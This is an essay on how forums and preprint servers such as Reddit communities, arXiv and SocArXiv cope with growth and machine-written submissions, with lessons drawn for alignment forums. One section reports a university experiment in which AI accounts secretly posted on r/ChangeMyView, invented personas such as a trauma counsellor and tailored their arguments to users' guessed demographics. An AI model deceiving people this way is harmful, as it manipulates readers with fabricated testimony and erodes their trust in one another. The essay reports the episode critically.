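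NoSleep, a subreddit for horror stories, risked the same fate. Its readers must treat every story as true, so the rules forbid comments that ask whether the events happened or even praise the writing. It had about 240,000 subscribers when it became a default subreddit on 7 May 2014. Within a month it had twice as many, and few of the new subscribers knew about the pretence.

Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, interviewed 12 people from NoSleep, including its founder. Most thought the community had handled the surge well, and they gave much of the credit to the moderators. There were about a dozen moderators when the surge began, and they recruited more as it continued. They removed even friendly comments that broke the pretence, and used a private subreddit to agree on decisions and draft announcements. Ordinary readers downvoted comments that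 broke the pretence until Reddit hid them, so the moderators did not have to get to each one quickly. Software caught simple violations, displayed a reminder inside the empty comment box and limited authors to one story a day.

Alignment forums could copy only some of this. A NoSleep reader can recognise "nice story" as a violation in a second, so thousands of people can help enforce the rule. Few readers can tell when an interpretability experiment proves nothing, and those who can may need an hour. The daily limit is easier to copy because applying it requires no judgement.

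Keeping order on NoSleep also had drawbacks. After the surge, the moderators tightened the rule that stories must be believable and banned demons and vampires, which annoyed established writers who thought they could make such stories convincing. One of them now writes there less. Another member found the comments stilted. Kiene and colleagues found only one former member to interview, so they probably heard too little from the people who disliked the changes most.

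*Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) is a broader study of 45.7 million comments from ten subreddits that became defaults, including NoSleep. It compared the 12 months before the change with the six months around it and the 12 months after that.

| Measure | Around the change | In the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Average comment score | 0.35 points lower | 0.30 points higher |
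| Share of comments with complaining phrases, such as "shitpost" | 0.11 percentage points lower | 0.10 percentage points lower |
| Difference in topics from the rest of Reddit | No significant change | No significant change |

Scores were also about 0.6 points higher in months when moderators deleted more than roughly a tenth of comments. Heavy moderation made no significant difference to complaints.

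The higher scores are weak evidence that the comments improved. A score is upvotes minus downvotes, so it can rise because more people vote, and one of the ten subreddits went from 240,000 subscribers to more than 3 million in a year. Scores also rose steadily at a similar subreddit that never became a default. Lin and colleagues did not separate the newcomers' votes from those of older members, who may have been unhappy and outnumbered. The result for topics is harder to explain away, but a forum can stay on its subject while the discussion gets shallower, as would happen if confused posts about AI overran LessWrong.

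As a subreddit gained active commenters, they concentrated on a smaller share of its posts, and this shift was steepest while the subreddit was still small. A newcomer's post on a growing forum may therefore get fewer replies even if nobody's standards have changed.

The subscriber counts also exaggerate how long the pressure lasted. NoSleep's kept climbing, reaching 7.8 million by October 2016. But the number of people who commented each month jumped when it became a default and then grew by only 8% over the next year. At the subreddit for books it fell by 9%, while at DataIsBeautiful it tripled. Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model for these differences:

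commenters next month = (1 − p) × commenters this month + c,

where p is the share who leave and c is the number who arrive. The total settles at c/p, so a forum that loses people quickly soon stops growing. NoSleep's moderators mostly had to adjust once, to a new and fairly steady level. Machine-written submissions offer no such relief, because c can keep rising for as long as text gets cheaper to produce.

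### Showing newcomers the rules

NoSleep's reminder in the comment box was one of many changes, so nobody can say how much it helped. *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016) tested a similar reminder by itself on r/science, which had 13.5 million subscribers and about 1,200 volunteer moderators. The moderators were removing roughly half of newcomers' comments. For 29 days in August and September 2016, software put the reminder at the top of randomly chosen discussions. The moderators arranged not to see which discussions had it.

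The notice warned that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. It also gave the number of moderators and said they encouraged respectful discussion, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules. Across 2,190 discussions of journal articles and 18,264 comments from newcomers, the notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points. It also increased the number of newcomers' comments by 70%.

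Many people had expected strict rules to scare newcomers away, so the second result was good news for a forum that wanted more of them. But it also meant more work for the moderators. Suppose a set of discussions would have attracted 100 newcomers' comments without the notice, and the moderators would have removed about 47 of them. With the notice there would be 170 comments, and the moderators would have to remove about 67, over 40% more, even though a larger share of comments followed the rules. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Matias (2016) estimated a smaller rise in newcomers' comments. He also measured the workload directly and found that the notice increased removals of all comments by 36% in ordinary discussions.

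The same analysis covered 24 question-and-answer sessions with scientists, where a notice had the opposite effect and cut newcomers' comments by about 65%. Matias hadn't predicted this, and 24 sessions is a very small sample. The notice was also different. It was longer, didn't give the number of moderators, and explained how students and academics could display their credentials. The notice may have convinced some people that the discussion was not for them. An alignment forum that opens its guidance with a list of qualifications could discourage newcomers in the same way.

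The experiment doesn't show whether the notice changed how people behaved or which people chose to comment. Reminders alone may do little. In *Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (2024) tested seven kinds of message on 4,081 people as they entered a simulated social media feed, and none significantly changed how much they engaged with harmful posts. Those participants were reacting to other people's posts in an artificial setting, while r/science's newcomers were writing their own comments and had just read that 1,200 people might delete them. That threat may account for much of the notice's effect.

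LessWrong already sends new users its guidance before they post, and could test that guidance in the same way. It could show half of first-time authors a three-line summary of the rules beside the submit button, then compare how many posts each half submitted and how many the moderators accepted. Moderators there have little time, so the number of bad posts would matter as much as the acceptance rate.

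### When the newcomer uses a machine

The studies of NoSleep, the ten default subreddits and r/science are about people who can learn a forum's norms and may care whether its members accept them. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators from subreddits that restricted AI content (*There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, 2023). Seven said they had seen less of it since their communities made rules. One from r/AskHistorians thought people used AI less now that they knew it was unwelcome. Nobody has checked these impressions against data, but they fit the result from r/science, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer to be helpful can read a notice and stop.

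A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive was less hopeful, saying that "Bots obviously don't read rules." That was true of the spam programs of 2023, but an AI agent can now read a forum's rules before it posts. Whether it obeys them depends partly on its instructions. Forums might be able to make use of AI's ability to read rules. Some of LessWrong's newcomers seem to arrive because a chatbot suggested the site, so a short, plain page with the rule that first posts may not contain AI text could reach them through the chatbot, even if they would never have opened the page themselves. This would be easy to test.

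Rules about AI were still rare in late 2024. Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2024), in *AI Rules?*, collected the rules of English-language subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024. Among subreddits present on both dates, the number with a rule about AI more than doubled, but only to 1.2%. Among the largest 1% of subreddits, 17% had one. The rules were most common in communities about art and celebrities, and were most often justified by concerns about quality and authenticity. They were less common in support groups, though groups without a rule may not have anticipated AI-written requests for support.

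The moderators interviewed in 2023 mostly relied on their own sense of what looked wrong, such as a sudden change in a user's style or an answer that didn't sound like the rest of the subreddit. They found checking slow, and because a false accusation can drive a member away, one team sometimes watched a suspect for a while before acting. Lloyd and colleagues worried that most of these moderators trusted their instincts without considering that those instincts might be biased against newcomers or people writing in a second language.

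Some of the automated accounts were used to build up reputation, since many subreddits require a certain amount of karma before a user can post. A moderator of r/news described accounts that had gained karma through automated comments and were then used to try to sway a news story. This practice, known as karma-farming, is a problem for any plan to trust LessWrong users with AI text once they reach 100 karma. The threshold would keep out careless newcomers, but a patient operator could reach it with a few months of agreeable comments.

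Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, bans all AI-generated comments. In July 2026 its moderator described readers learning to discount prose that sounds like AI. If readers do this reliably, posting such text becomes much less rewarding, and moderators don't have to find every case. But readers will miss AI-generated text they don't recognise, and they will also discount human writing that happens to sound like AI.

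### The ChangeMyView experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose mind changes awards a mark called a delta to the person who changed it. The two moderators from this subreddit in the 2023 interviews had rated AI content a low concern. One admitted that AI made trolling easier, but thought trolls were not hard to spot there.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the subreddit to test how persuasive they were. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the system. For each post, language models wrote sixteen possible replies, another model chose the best in a knockout contest, and the software posted the winner after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had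 guessed from their earlier posts. The released archive contains 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it was over.

The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers knowingly broke the subreddit's rule against AI comments, because they thought disclosure would make the study impossible and the question was important enough to justify doing so. The university formally warned the lead researcher, but said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. Reddit suspended the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion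 Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model classify every comment in the archive. About 43% claimed a personal identity, 65% appealed to first-hand experience, and 75% cited an outside source such as a law or a report. Earlier studies of the subreddit found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. The comparison is approximate because it uses different discussions and relies on a model's labels. The AI accounts were also built to win arguments, so other people's use of chatbots may look quite different.

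The episode strongly supports the testimony argument. Somebody persuaded by a trauma counsellor's description of patients has relied on patients who never existed. The episode also exposes a weakness in asking authors to vouch for AI text. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, but they were checking for potential harm and allowed the invented life stories. Human review gives readers little assurance that a text is true unless the reviewer checked for that.

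Questioning the author doesn't help much either, since a model can invent answers as easily as it invented the first story. On an alignment forum, the equivalent of the counsellor's patients is a claim such as "I ran this on three models and saw the same effect." Readers can ask for the code and outputs, which are much harder to fake convincingly than a memory, and someone else can run the code.

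Members of r/ChangeMyView also lost confidence in one another. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the subreddit could serve its purpose if they didn't. One reader of Retraction Watch's report wrote that they would stop letting online arguments change their mind if bot comments became common. That would be a serious loss for alignment research, where people have to be willing to change their views when a stranger finds an error. The moderators had often given data to researchers who asked first, so they were not against research as such.

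### AI models as moderators

If AI can write this well, it might also help sort posts. The LessWrong commenter who wanted an AI to grade posts had no evidence on whether this would work, but studies of Reddit now provide some.

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (*VASTU*, 2026) tested whether models can recognise what a particular community likes. They took 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits and asked models to tell those in the top 5% by score from those in the bottom 70%. The usual measure is the chance that a model ranks a random popular comment above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

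| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given only the comment and basic instructions | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, also given the community and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Small language models trained on the community's comments | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| A text classifier trained separately for each community | 0.74 |

Given basic instructions, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had valued. They applied a general idea of quality and overlooked inside references, casual jokes and plain accounts of personal experience. Asking them to reason step by step made no consistent difference.

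The models in the test are old, and the comments date from 2016 and 2017. Newer models may do better. Some of the errors must also come from the votes themselves, because a comment's score depends on when it appeared and who had voted before, which no model could infer from the text. Still, a small classifier trained on a community's own votes beat a far larger model given only a description of the community. LessWrong could train a classifier on its archive, but it would learn the voters' mistakes along with their standards. Using it to find neglected posts for a person to read would therefore be safer than using it to reject anything.

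Human moderators don't always agree either. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million decisions to remove or approve content, from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs. About one case in seven was disputed, meaning at least two moderators made opposing decisions about the same item. Disputes were more common over trolling and organised raids from other communities, where moderators have to guess what somebody intended, than over spam and formatting errors.

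Almost half of the disputes involved a bot, usually a simple one that looks for banned words. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the item 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a human acted first. People then restored much of what the bots had removed. Alipour and colleagues also tested modern language models on a sample of the cases. The models did worse on the disputed ones, and were more consistent when the right decision was to remove something than when it was to approve it. A forum that lets software reject posts by itself should therefore expect most of the mistakes to be false rejections, unless people regularly check what was removed.

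The share of one in seven may not apply elsewhere, because most of the 24 subreddits were about politics or other controversial subjects, where people report and contest more decisions. But the logs show a dispute only if a second moderator acted on the same item, and many decisions never get a second look. Moderators might have disagreed more often if two of them had judged every item.

Alipour and colleagues also found that moderators who overturned a colleague's decision had served longer than that colleague, by an average of 51 days. They interpret this as experts correcting beginners. But some of these moderators had been in the job for years, so such a small difference is weak evidence that the second decision was better.

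LessWrong could measure how often its moderators disagree by having two of them independently judge a random tenth of first posts. Frequent disagreement would show that some authors were being rejected because of which moderator reviewed their post. The disputed posts would also make a good test for an AI grader, since a model that agrees with the moderators only about obvious spam would save them little time on difficult cases.

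## Preprint servers: endorsement, submission caps and pauses

A preprint server, which publishes research papers before peer review, has to decide whether to accept a paper before announcing it, because announced papers stay in the permanent scholarly record. The largest of these servers, arXiv, has tightened its rules repeatedly since October 2025 as machine-written papers have multiplied. SocArXiv, a much smaller server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months and then wrote a policy on how authors may use AI.

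### What the servers check

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in the fields they cover. They check that a submission is original research in proper scholarly form, that it is in the right category and that people in the field would find it of interest. They don't establish whether the results are correct, and they give authors no feedback. SocArXiv also has a low bar. Under its *Moderation Policy* (2025), a paper must at least claim to add something to knowledge, or review earlier work critically. Moderators search the internet to see whether somebody else has claimed the work, and they tell rejected authors why. Readers of both servers have to judge for themselves whether a paper is any good.

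Singh (2025) reports that Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv in 1991, calls its screening "career review" rather than peer review. An experienced moderator could usually tell quickly whether an author knew the field's literature and methods. A paper claiming that Einstein was wrong would fail if it showed no understanding of why that was so improbable.

Alignment researchers depend on arXiv largely because other computer scientists do. CERN Courier (2026) describes it as the main channel for circulating papers in computer science, mathematics and physics before peer review. A machine learning researcher who never opens LessWrong may still come across an alignment paper on arXiv, and can cite it months before a conference accepts it. If arXiv rejects a paper, its author can post it on a forum, but will probably reach fewer people outside the field.

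### When good prose stops helping

Moderators can no longer rely on a quick look to screen papers. Ginsparg told Singh that the abstract and even single paragraphs of a machine-written paper may look reasonable, and that the missing steps become obvious only when someone tries to follow the logic. Screening the 40,363 papers that arXiv received in September 2026 would take about 670 hours at one minute per paper, and about 6,700 hours at ten minutes.

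This fits the finding by Kusumegi and colleagues that complex prose had become a bad sign in LLM-assisted papers. They identified such papers with a detector built by comparing the words in pre-2023 abstracts with those in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them, and measured complexity by sentence and word length. The reversal remained after they adjusted for field and for month of posting, which mattered because newer papers had had less time to find a publisher. Promotional language showed the same pattern. Ginsparg co-wrote the study, so his account and these results are not fully independent.

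The researchers warn that reviewers who can't trust prose as a sign of quality may fall back on an author's pedigree and institution. That would take away some of the benefit LLMs have given people who write in a second language. arXiv has long used such a marker to decide who may submit.

### Endorsement by an established author

An author needs an endorsement before submitting to an arXiv category for the first time. The endorser must have several papers in that area from the past five years, and should either know the author or see the paper. Endorsers are supposed to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field, but they don't have to read the paper closely or check that it is right.

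Until January 2026, most academics did not have to ask anyone for an endorsement to submit to arXiv, because an email address from a university or research institution was enough. Ginsparg saw the weakness of this rule when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content, recommended arXiv and advised registering with an institutional address. Alumni and hospital staff often have such addresses too.

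On 21 January, arXiv stopped endorsing first-time authors on the basis of an institutional email address alone, and now requires them to find an endorser in their own field unless they qualify for automatic endorsement (Jones, 2026). In mathematics, authors qualify only if they have both an institutional email address and a paper that a co-author has already put on arXiv, according to *Math Endorsement*.

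The endorsement rule makes little work for arXiv because established authors do the vouching. For a student whose supervisor publishes there, getting an endorsement may take one email. An independent researcher may have to write to strangers, and arXiv asks people not to contact many endorsers at once. In *Open Letter* (2026), one such researcher describes proposing a provisional route for people without a sponsor and requesting a disability accommodation. arXiv replied that it could not make exceptions. We can't tell from one complaint how many worthwhile papers the rule keeps out. Alignment researchers without university contacts have one advantage, since they may already have argued with published authors in a comment section and can ask one of them for an endorsement.

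An author also needs an endorsement only once per area, and can then keep submitting there without asking anyone again. arXiv received about 26,000 papers in September 2025, before the change, and over 50% more a year later. Requiring newcomers to be endorsed did not bring the total down, though growth might have been even faster under the old rule.

### Review and position papers in computer science

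Since 31 October 2025, arXiv has accepted computer science review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion, only after a journal or conference has accepted them following peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media attributed the change to an onslaught of AI-generated papers. These papers were easy to generate in bulk because a chatbot can produce a passable survey without anyone running an experiment.

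arXiv said this was not technically a new rule. Neither type had ever been on its official list, but moderators had let them in at their discretion. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology, and arXiv may extend the practice to other fields if they have the same trouble, The Decoder reports.

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, objected that such papers come disproportionately from people who are young, have little computing power or are at institutions with little publishing experience. The objection, quoted on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, is particularly relevant to alignment because much of the field's work is conceptual argument. A moderator could easily mistake a careful argument about how a future system might behave for a position paper. Its author would then have to get it through peer review before posting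 it, and avoiding that delay was the reason for using a preprint server.

Authors at rich institutions have other options. The Stanford Digital Repository responded to the restriction by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to post their papers there and get a permanent identifier immediately. Those papers can be cited, but they won't appear in arXiv's daily listings. An unaffiliated author can post on a forum or a personal site.

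### Suspensions and the cap

In May 2026 arXiv also announced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked LLM output. arXiv requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, or a note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. After the suspension, many authors will have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions. Research integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The high standard of evidence should make wrongful suspensions rare, but authors can avoid the penalty by reading the draft before they submit it, even if the paper has no substance.

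On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two new submissions per calendar month. Since 2024, it has also limited each person to three papers in process at once. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit, and submissions almost doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated nearly 9,000 support tickets. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI.

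Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, gave a more specific reason in a statement quoted by Gault (2026). A fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers, which take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers can wait days or weeks. arXiv has also seen more thin papers and more "salami" papers, in which authors split one study into several papers.

The cap applies to all categories combined and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on a social network for mathematicians. The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to get around the cap by taking turns submitting papers.

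### Why the total kept rising

arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, and submissions had been growing by an average of about 3.7% a month over the previous year. October also has an extra day. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and without it the figure might have been higher, but there is no sign of a sharp drop.

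Capping each person's submissions may do little to reduce the total. Suppose 30,000 people submit 38,000 papers in a month: 25,000 send one each, 4,000 send two and 1,000 send five. A cap of two papers per person would cut the total by 3,000, or 8%, to 35,000. If submissions then resumed growing at 3.7% a month, they would pass 38,000 again in the third month. If co-authors submitted half of the surplus papers, the total would initially fall by only 4%.

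Some of the remaining papers are only delayed. An author with four ready in October can submit two that month and two in November, so over a year the cap reduces submissions only from people who would have sent more than 24.

The cap may still help the moderators more than these totals suggest. If each paper from the 1,000 heaviest submitters takes three times as long to assess as an ordinary one, the cap saves 19% of the moderators' time in the first month. This is the better argument for the cap, but it depends on Dietterich being right that the heaviest submitters cause much of the trouble.

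The evidence is mixed on whether the surge comes from authors submitting more or from new submitters. Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author across open repositories. A year earlier, Ginsparg had told Singh that the surge came mainly from new submitters, whom a cap of two would barely affect. Both accounts may have been accurate when given, and the study by Kusumegi and colleagues allows a rough check. Submissions to arXiv grew by nearly 10% a year from 2016 to 2024. If that growth had continued, and every author had also begun writing 36% more, as the study's LLM users did on arXiv, arXiv would have received about 33,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 6,700 fewer than it did. The extra papers must have come from an unusual number of newcomers, or from authors whose newer models helped them more than those of 2024. The calculation can't separate the two, and it is especially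 uncertain for AI, which the 36% estimate left out. 闻乐 (2026), at the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years while other categories roughly doubled.

### Who bears the cost of the cap

Avasthi (2026) argues that the cap mostly misses the people causing the problem, because paper mills, which sell fake research, can rotate submitters as easily as real laboratories can. Those it does affect include a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, a student posting thesis chapters, and anybody with a conference deadline. A mistaken rejection now also uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. An author who withdraws a paper before arXiv announces it keeps the submission slot, which may encourage cautious people to give up on unusual work.

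A cap of two submissions a month is hardest on people who work alone, because they have no co-author to submit for them. Independent alignment researchers often work alone, and with capable AI agents some could honestly finish more than two studies a month. But many of those studies would probably be better combined into one longer paper, and two submissions a month is more than most people need.

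Avasthi would rather have arXiv fast-track papers that link their claims to raw data, code and version histories, and use software to check whether the statistics can be recomputed. Honest researchers produce these records anyway, and they are harder to fake in bulk than prose. This would suit experimental work but do less for conceptual arguments, which may have no record except their drafts. It also would not have caught many of LessWrong's chatbot-assisted newcomers, who often seem to have run real code on experiments that could not show anything.

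### SocArXiv's pause and its policy

SocArXiv had fewer tools than arXiv. Its volunteers could not sort papers by subject, so they all worked through the same queue. In autumn 2025 SocArXiv began requiring submitters to have an ORCID, a public identifier for researchers, and stopped taking papers in the arts and humanities, which accounted for much of the junk.

In November SocArXiv paused new submissions about AI models and theories about the future of AI. It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted and, case by case, for empirical studies of AI's effects on society. The pause let moderators reject a paper for its subject without working out whether a machine had written it. Philip Cohen, SocArXiv's director, says it was also meant to encourage authors to take such work elsewhere and to give the team time to write a policy. The pause covered careful work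 as well as junk, so a sociologist with a careful theory of how societies might lose control of AI would have had to wait or submit it elsewhere.

SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (8 March 2026) replaced the pause with rules on AI use. Authors who disclose it may use AI to translate, search the literature, copy-edit, analyse data and take dictation. They may not use generated text verbatim, invent human subjects or present a chatbot conversation as an interview. The policy lists warning signs, including fanciful equations, grand frameworks that unite several major theories, and long descriptions of methods with no results. Moderators can put a doubtful paper on hold and move on to papers that look more human.

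The team insists on human judgement and refuses to enter what Cohen calls a "technological arms race". The policy mentions machine assessment as one way of spotting suspect papers, but moderators won't defer to it. arXiv does use a detection algorithm. Its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that testing and installing such tools is hard work because they soon go out of date as AI improves and users react.

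Human judgement doesn't remove the problem. SocArXiv expects chatbots to learn its rules and produce papers that follow them exactly, and a model can avoid fanciful equations as easily as it can avoid certain words. A paper that a sociologist finds worth reading is harder to fake, but judging whether a paper is worth reading takes longer. The team also admits that it can't promise perfect consistency.

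While SocArXiv was still discussing the policy, it received a paper that moderators would have accepted a few years before. The paper was dull and its literature review was weak, but the statistics looked competent and the references seemed to be real. The author had shared the code and disclosed that AI tools had written nearly all the text. Under the March policy, that disclosure is enough to reject the paper. Another author could do the same study with the same tools, reword the text by hand and have a better chance of acceptance. A rule that depends on disclosure can therefore penalise honesty, much as one did at the EA Forum.

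### Rationing by person, topic or sponsor

| What the server limits | Example | Work for the server | Who loses good work | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per person | arXiv's cap | Very little, because software can count | Productive authors, especially those working alone | Have somebody else submit |
| Topics or types of paper | SocArXiv's pause, arXiv's rule on reviews and position papers | A quick reading to classify each paper | Everyone with good work of that kind | Present the paper as something else |
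| Authors without a sponsor | arXiv's endorsement | Little, because established authors vouch | People with no contacts in the field | Find a careless endorser |

The cap would be nearly useless without endorsement, because a person who reached the limit could open another account. Endorsement makes each new account harder to get, and the cap limits how many submissions one careless endorsement can let in. LessWrong's rate limits lack this protection because anyone can register under a new name and rejoin the queue of first posts.

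Restricting a topic gives the quickest relief when most of the bad work is about that topic, but alignment forums can't pause posts about AI. They could pause a genre that moderators recognise at once, such as transcripts of chatbots that claim to have woken up. The relief might not last, because even without a pause, LessWrong's newcomers moved within a year from those transcripts to research-like posts, which take much longer to assess.

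The Alignment Forum already uses a kind of sponsorship when its members promote posts from LessWrong. An arXiv endorser vouches for a person, who can then submit repeatedly, while an Alignment Forum member vouches for one post that they have presumably read. Vouching for single posts takes more of the sponsors' time, but a mistake does less harm because it admits only one post.

LessWrong could try a similar but optional system for first posts. An established user who had read a newcomer's draft could vouch for it, and the moderators would review that draft first. Newcomers without contacts could still use the ordinary queue, though they might wait longer. The site could allow each established user two recommendations a month and withdraw the privilege from anyone whose choices the moderators kept rejecting.

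## Does screening make alignment research insular?

LessWrong's moderators, the Alignment Forum's members and arXiv's endorsers all belong to the field, and they help decide whose work is heard in it. If they share the field's mistakes, they may turn away the people best placed to point them out. Insularity is a community's failure to hear or take up relevant outside criticism. A charge of insularity is hard to prove, because every selective forum rejects some critics, and many of those critics are wrong.

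### Bubbles and echo chambers

*Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (C. Thi Nguyen, 2020) distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, members don't hear some relevant voices because their sources happen to omit those voices. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Members of an echo chamber must also accept certain core beliefs, which include reasons to trust insiders far more than anyone else.

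A bubble can form even when all of a person's sources are reliable. Nguyen imagines someone whose friends are all reliable professors of aesthetics. This person hears about every new development in opera but may miss developments in rap, or their country's slide into fascism. Showing people the missing arguments can burst a bubble, but it may backfire in an echo chamber, where members already have a reason to distrust the critic. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) says researchers have used both terms so loosely that their findings are hard to compare.

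Screening can unintentionally produce a bubble. Nguyen accepts that everyone needs a filter, but warns that filtering changes how much weight people should give to agreement among themselves. If a believer in the Paleo diet trusts certain peers because they believe in it too, their agreement is little extra evidence for the diet. Alignment Forum members usually earn their place by having existing members promote their work. If members tend to promote work that shares their assumptions, a consensus among them is weaker evidence than it looks. The problem is smaller if they promote careful work that they disagree with.

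There is less reason to call the forums echo chambers. LessWrong doesn't require agreement to post, and anyone can search its list of rejected posts for people turned away for dissenting. An EA Forum moderator banned a user for six months for trolling and noted that most of the user's posts attacked the movement's "groupthink". In *Moderator Comments*, the moderator hoped that the ban wouldn't make the site more like an echo chamber. Moderators who worry about this openly are probably not teaching members to distrust outsiders, but they may still be removing people members should hear from.

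### Longino's conditions for useful criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002) that science owes its objectivity to criticism within a community more than to the impartiality of individual scientists. Longino set four conditions for such criticism to work:

- People can criticise research in recognised public venues.
- The community takes up criticism, so that its beliefs change over time in response.
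- Critics and authors share some public standards that both can appeal to.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, except where they differ in knowledge or skill. Wealth or position shouldn't decide an argument.

The forums are fairly good venues for criticism, because a critic's comment appears directly under the post. But newcomers' comments have to wait for a moderator. In *What's Wrong With LessWrong?*, Isha Yiras Hashem (2026) describes not replying to posts after expecting to wait more than a week. Hashem also complained that people could discuss AI there only "in a particular register" and could not directly question the Sequences, the essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky that shaped the site. The moderators approved the complaint for publication, and Hashem conceded that this rather undermined it.

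Nobody has measured how often forum members take up the complaints that the forums publish. Researchers could randomly sample well-argued objections from a year or two ago and check whether the author revised the post or whether later posts on the subject addressed the objection. They would need to judge the quality of the objections first, since a healthy community should ignore many bad ones.

LessWrong's guide for new users and the Alignment Journal's acceptance criteria set shared standards, but in practice much depends on who is speaking. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions for a 2024 paper on its "epistemic culture", meaning how it decides what to believe. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation,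 and saw a risk that its members would all come to think alike. The 2026 paper proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work and share it publicly. That would help outsiders, because they can challenge a documented result more easily than a reputation.

The forums come closest to failing the condition on equality. LessWrong weights votes by karma, so established users' votes count for far more than newcomers'. Longino's condition allows experts more authority, so the weighting is acceptable to the extent that karma reflects knowledge of the subject. Karma reflects that knowledge only roughly.

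Jargon creates another inequality. Ahmed and colleagues list jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the community's influence. People who know the word "corrigibility" can use it in place of a paragraph about whether an AI will let humans correct it. But a moderator with one minute for a post may assume that an author who doesn't use such words hasn't read earlier work. LessWrong could test for this by rewriting a few accepted posts in the vocabulary of academic philosophy or machine learning and asking moderators who hadn't seen the originals to judge them.

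### How separate are AI safety and AI ethics?

The best measurements concern the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers mostly study how to control AI systems and prevent catastrophes, while ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and harms already happening. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject, and mapped who had co-written papers, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

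They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both fields. To test whether the pattern could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors and measured the network again.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs linked by five or fewer co-authorships | 16.9% | 21.5% |
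| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest safety–ethics paths that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

The first row shows a real but not enormous separation. The other two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. But the shuffled network depends on a few people nearly as much, so most of this concentration must come from how AI researchers collaborate in general.

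The 83.1% figure probably overstates how much of the work stays inside one field. About half of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields, and the figure probably counts collaborations between two of these authors as within a group. That would explain why it is higher than the figure for safety authors (73.5%) or ethics authors (68.2%).

Even a complete separation would not prove that either side refuses good criticism. People usually write papers with colleagues who have similar skills and attend the same conferences, and they can accept a critic's argument without writing a paper with that critic. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture this kind of influence. The two fields also disagree about substance, and a researcher who has heard an objection and rejected it may be wrong without being insular. Some ethics researchers think that work on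 existential risk takes money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, while some engineers find calls for justice too vague to build into a model.

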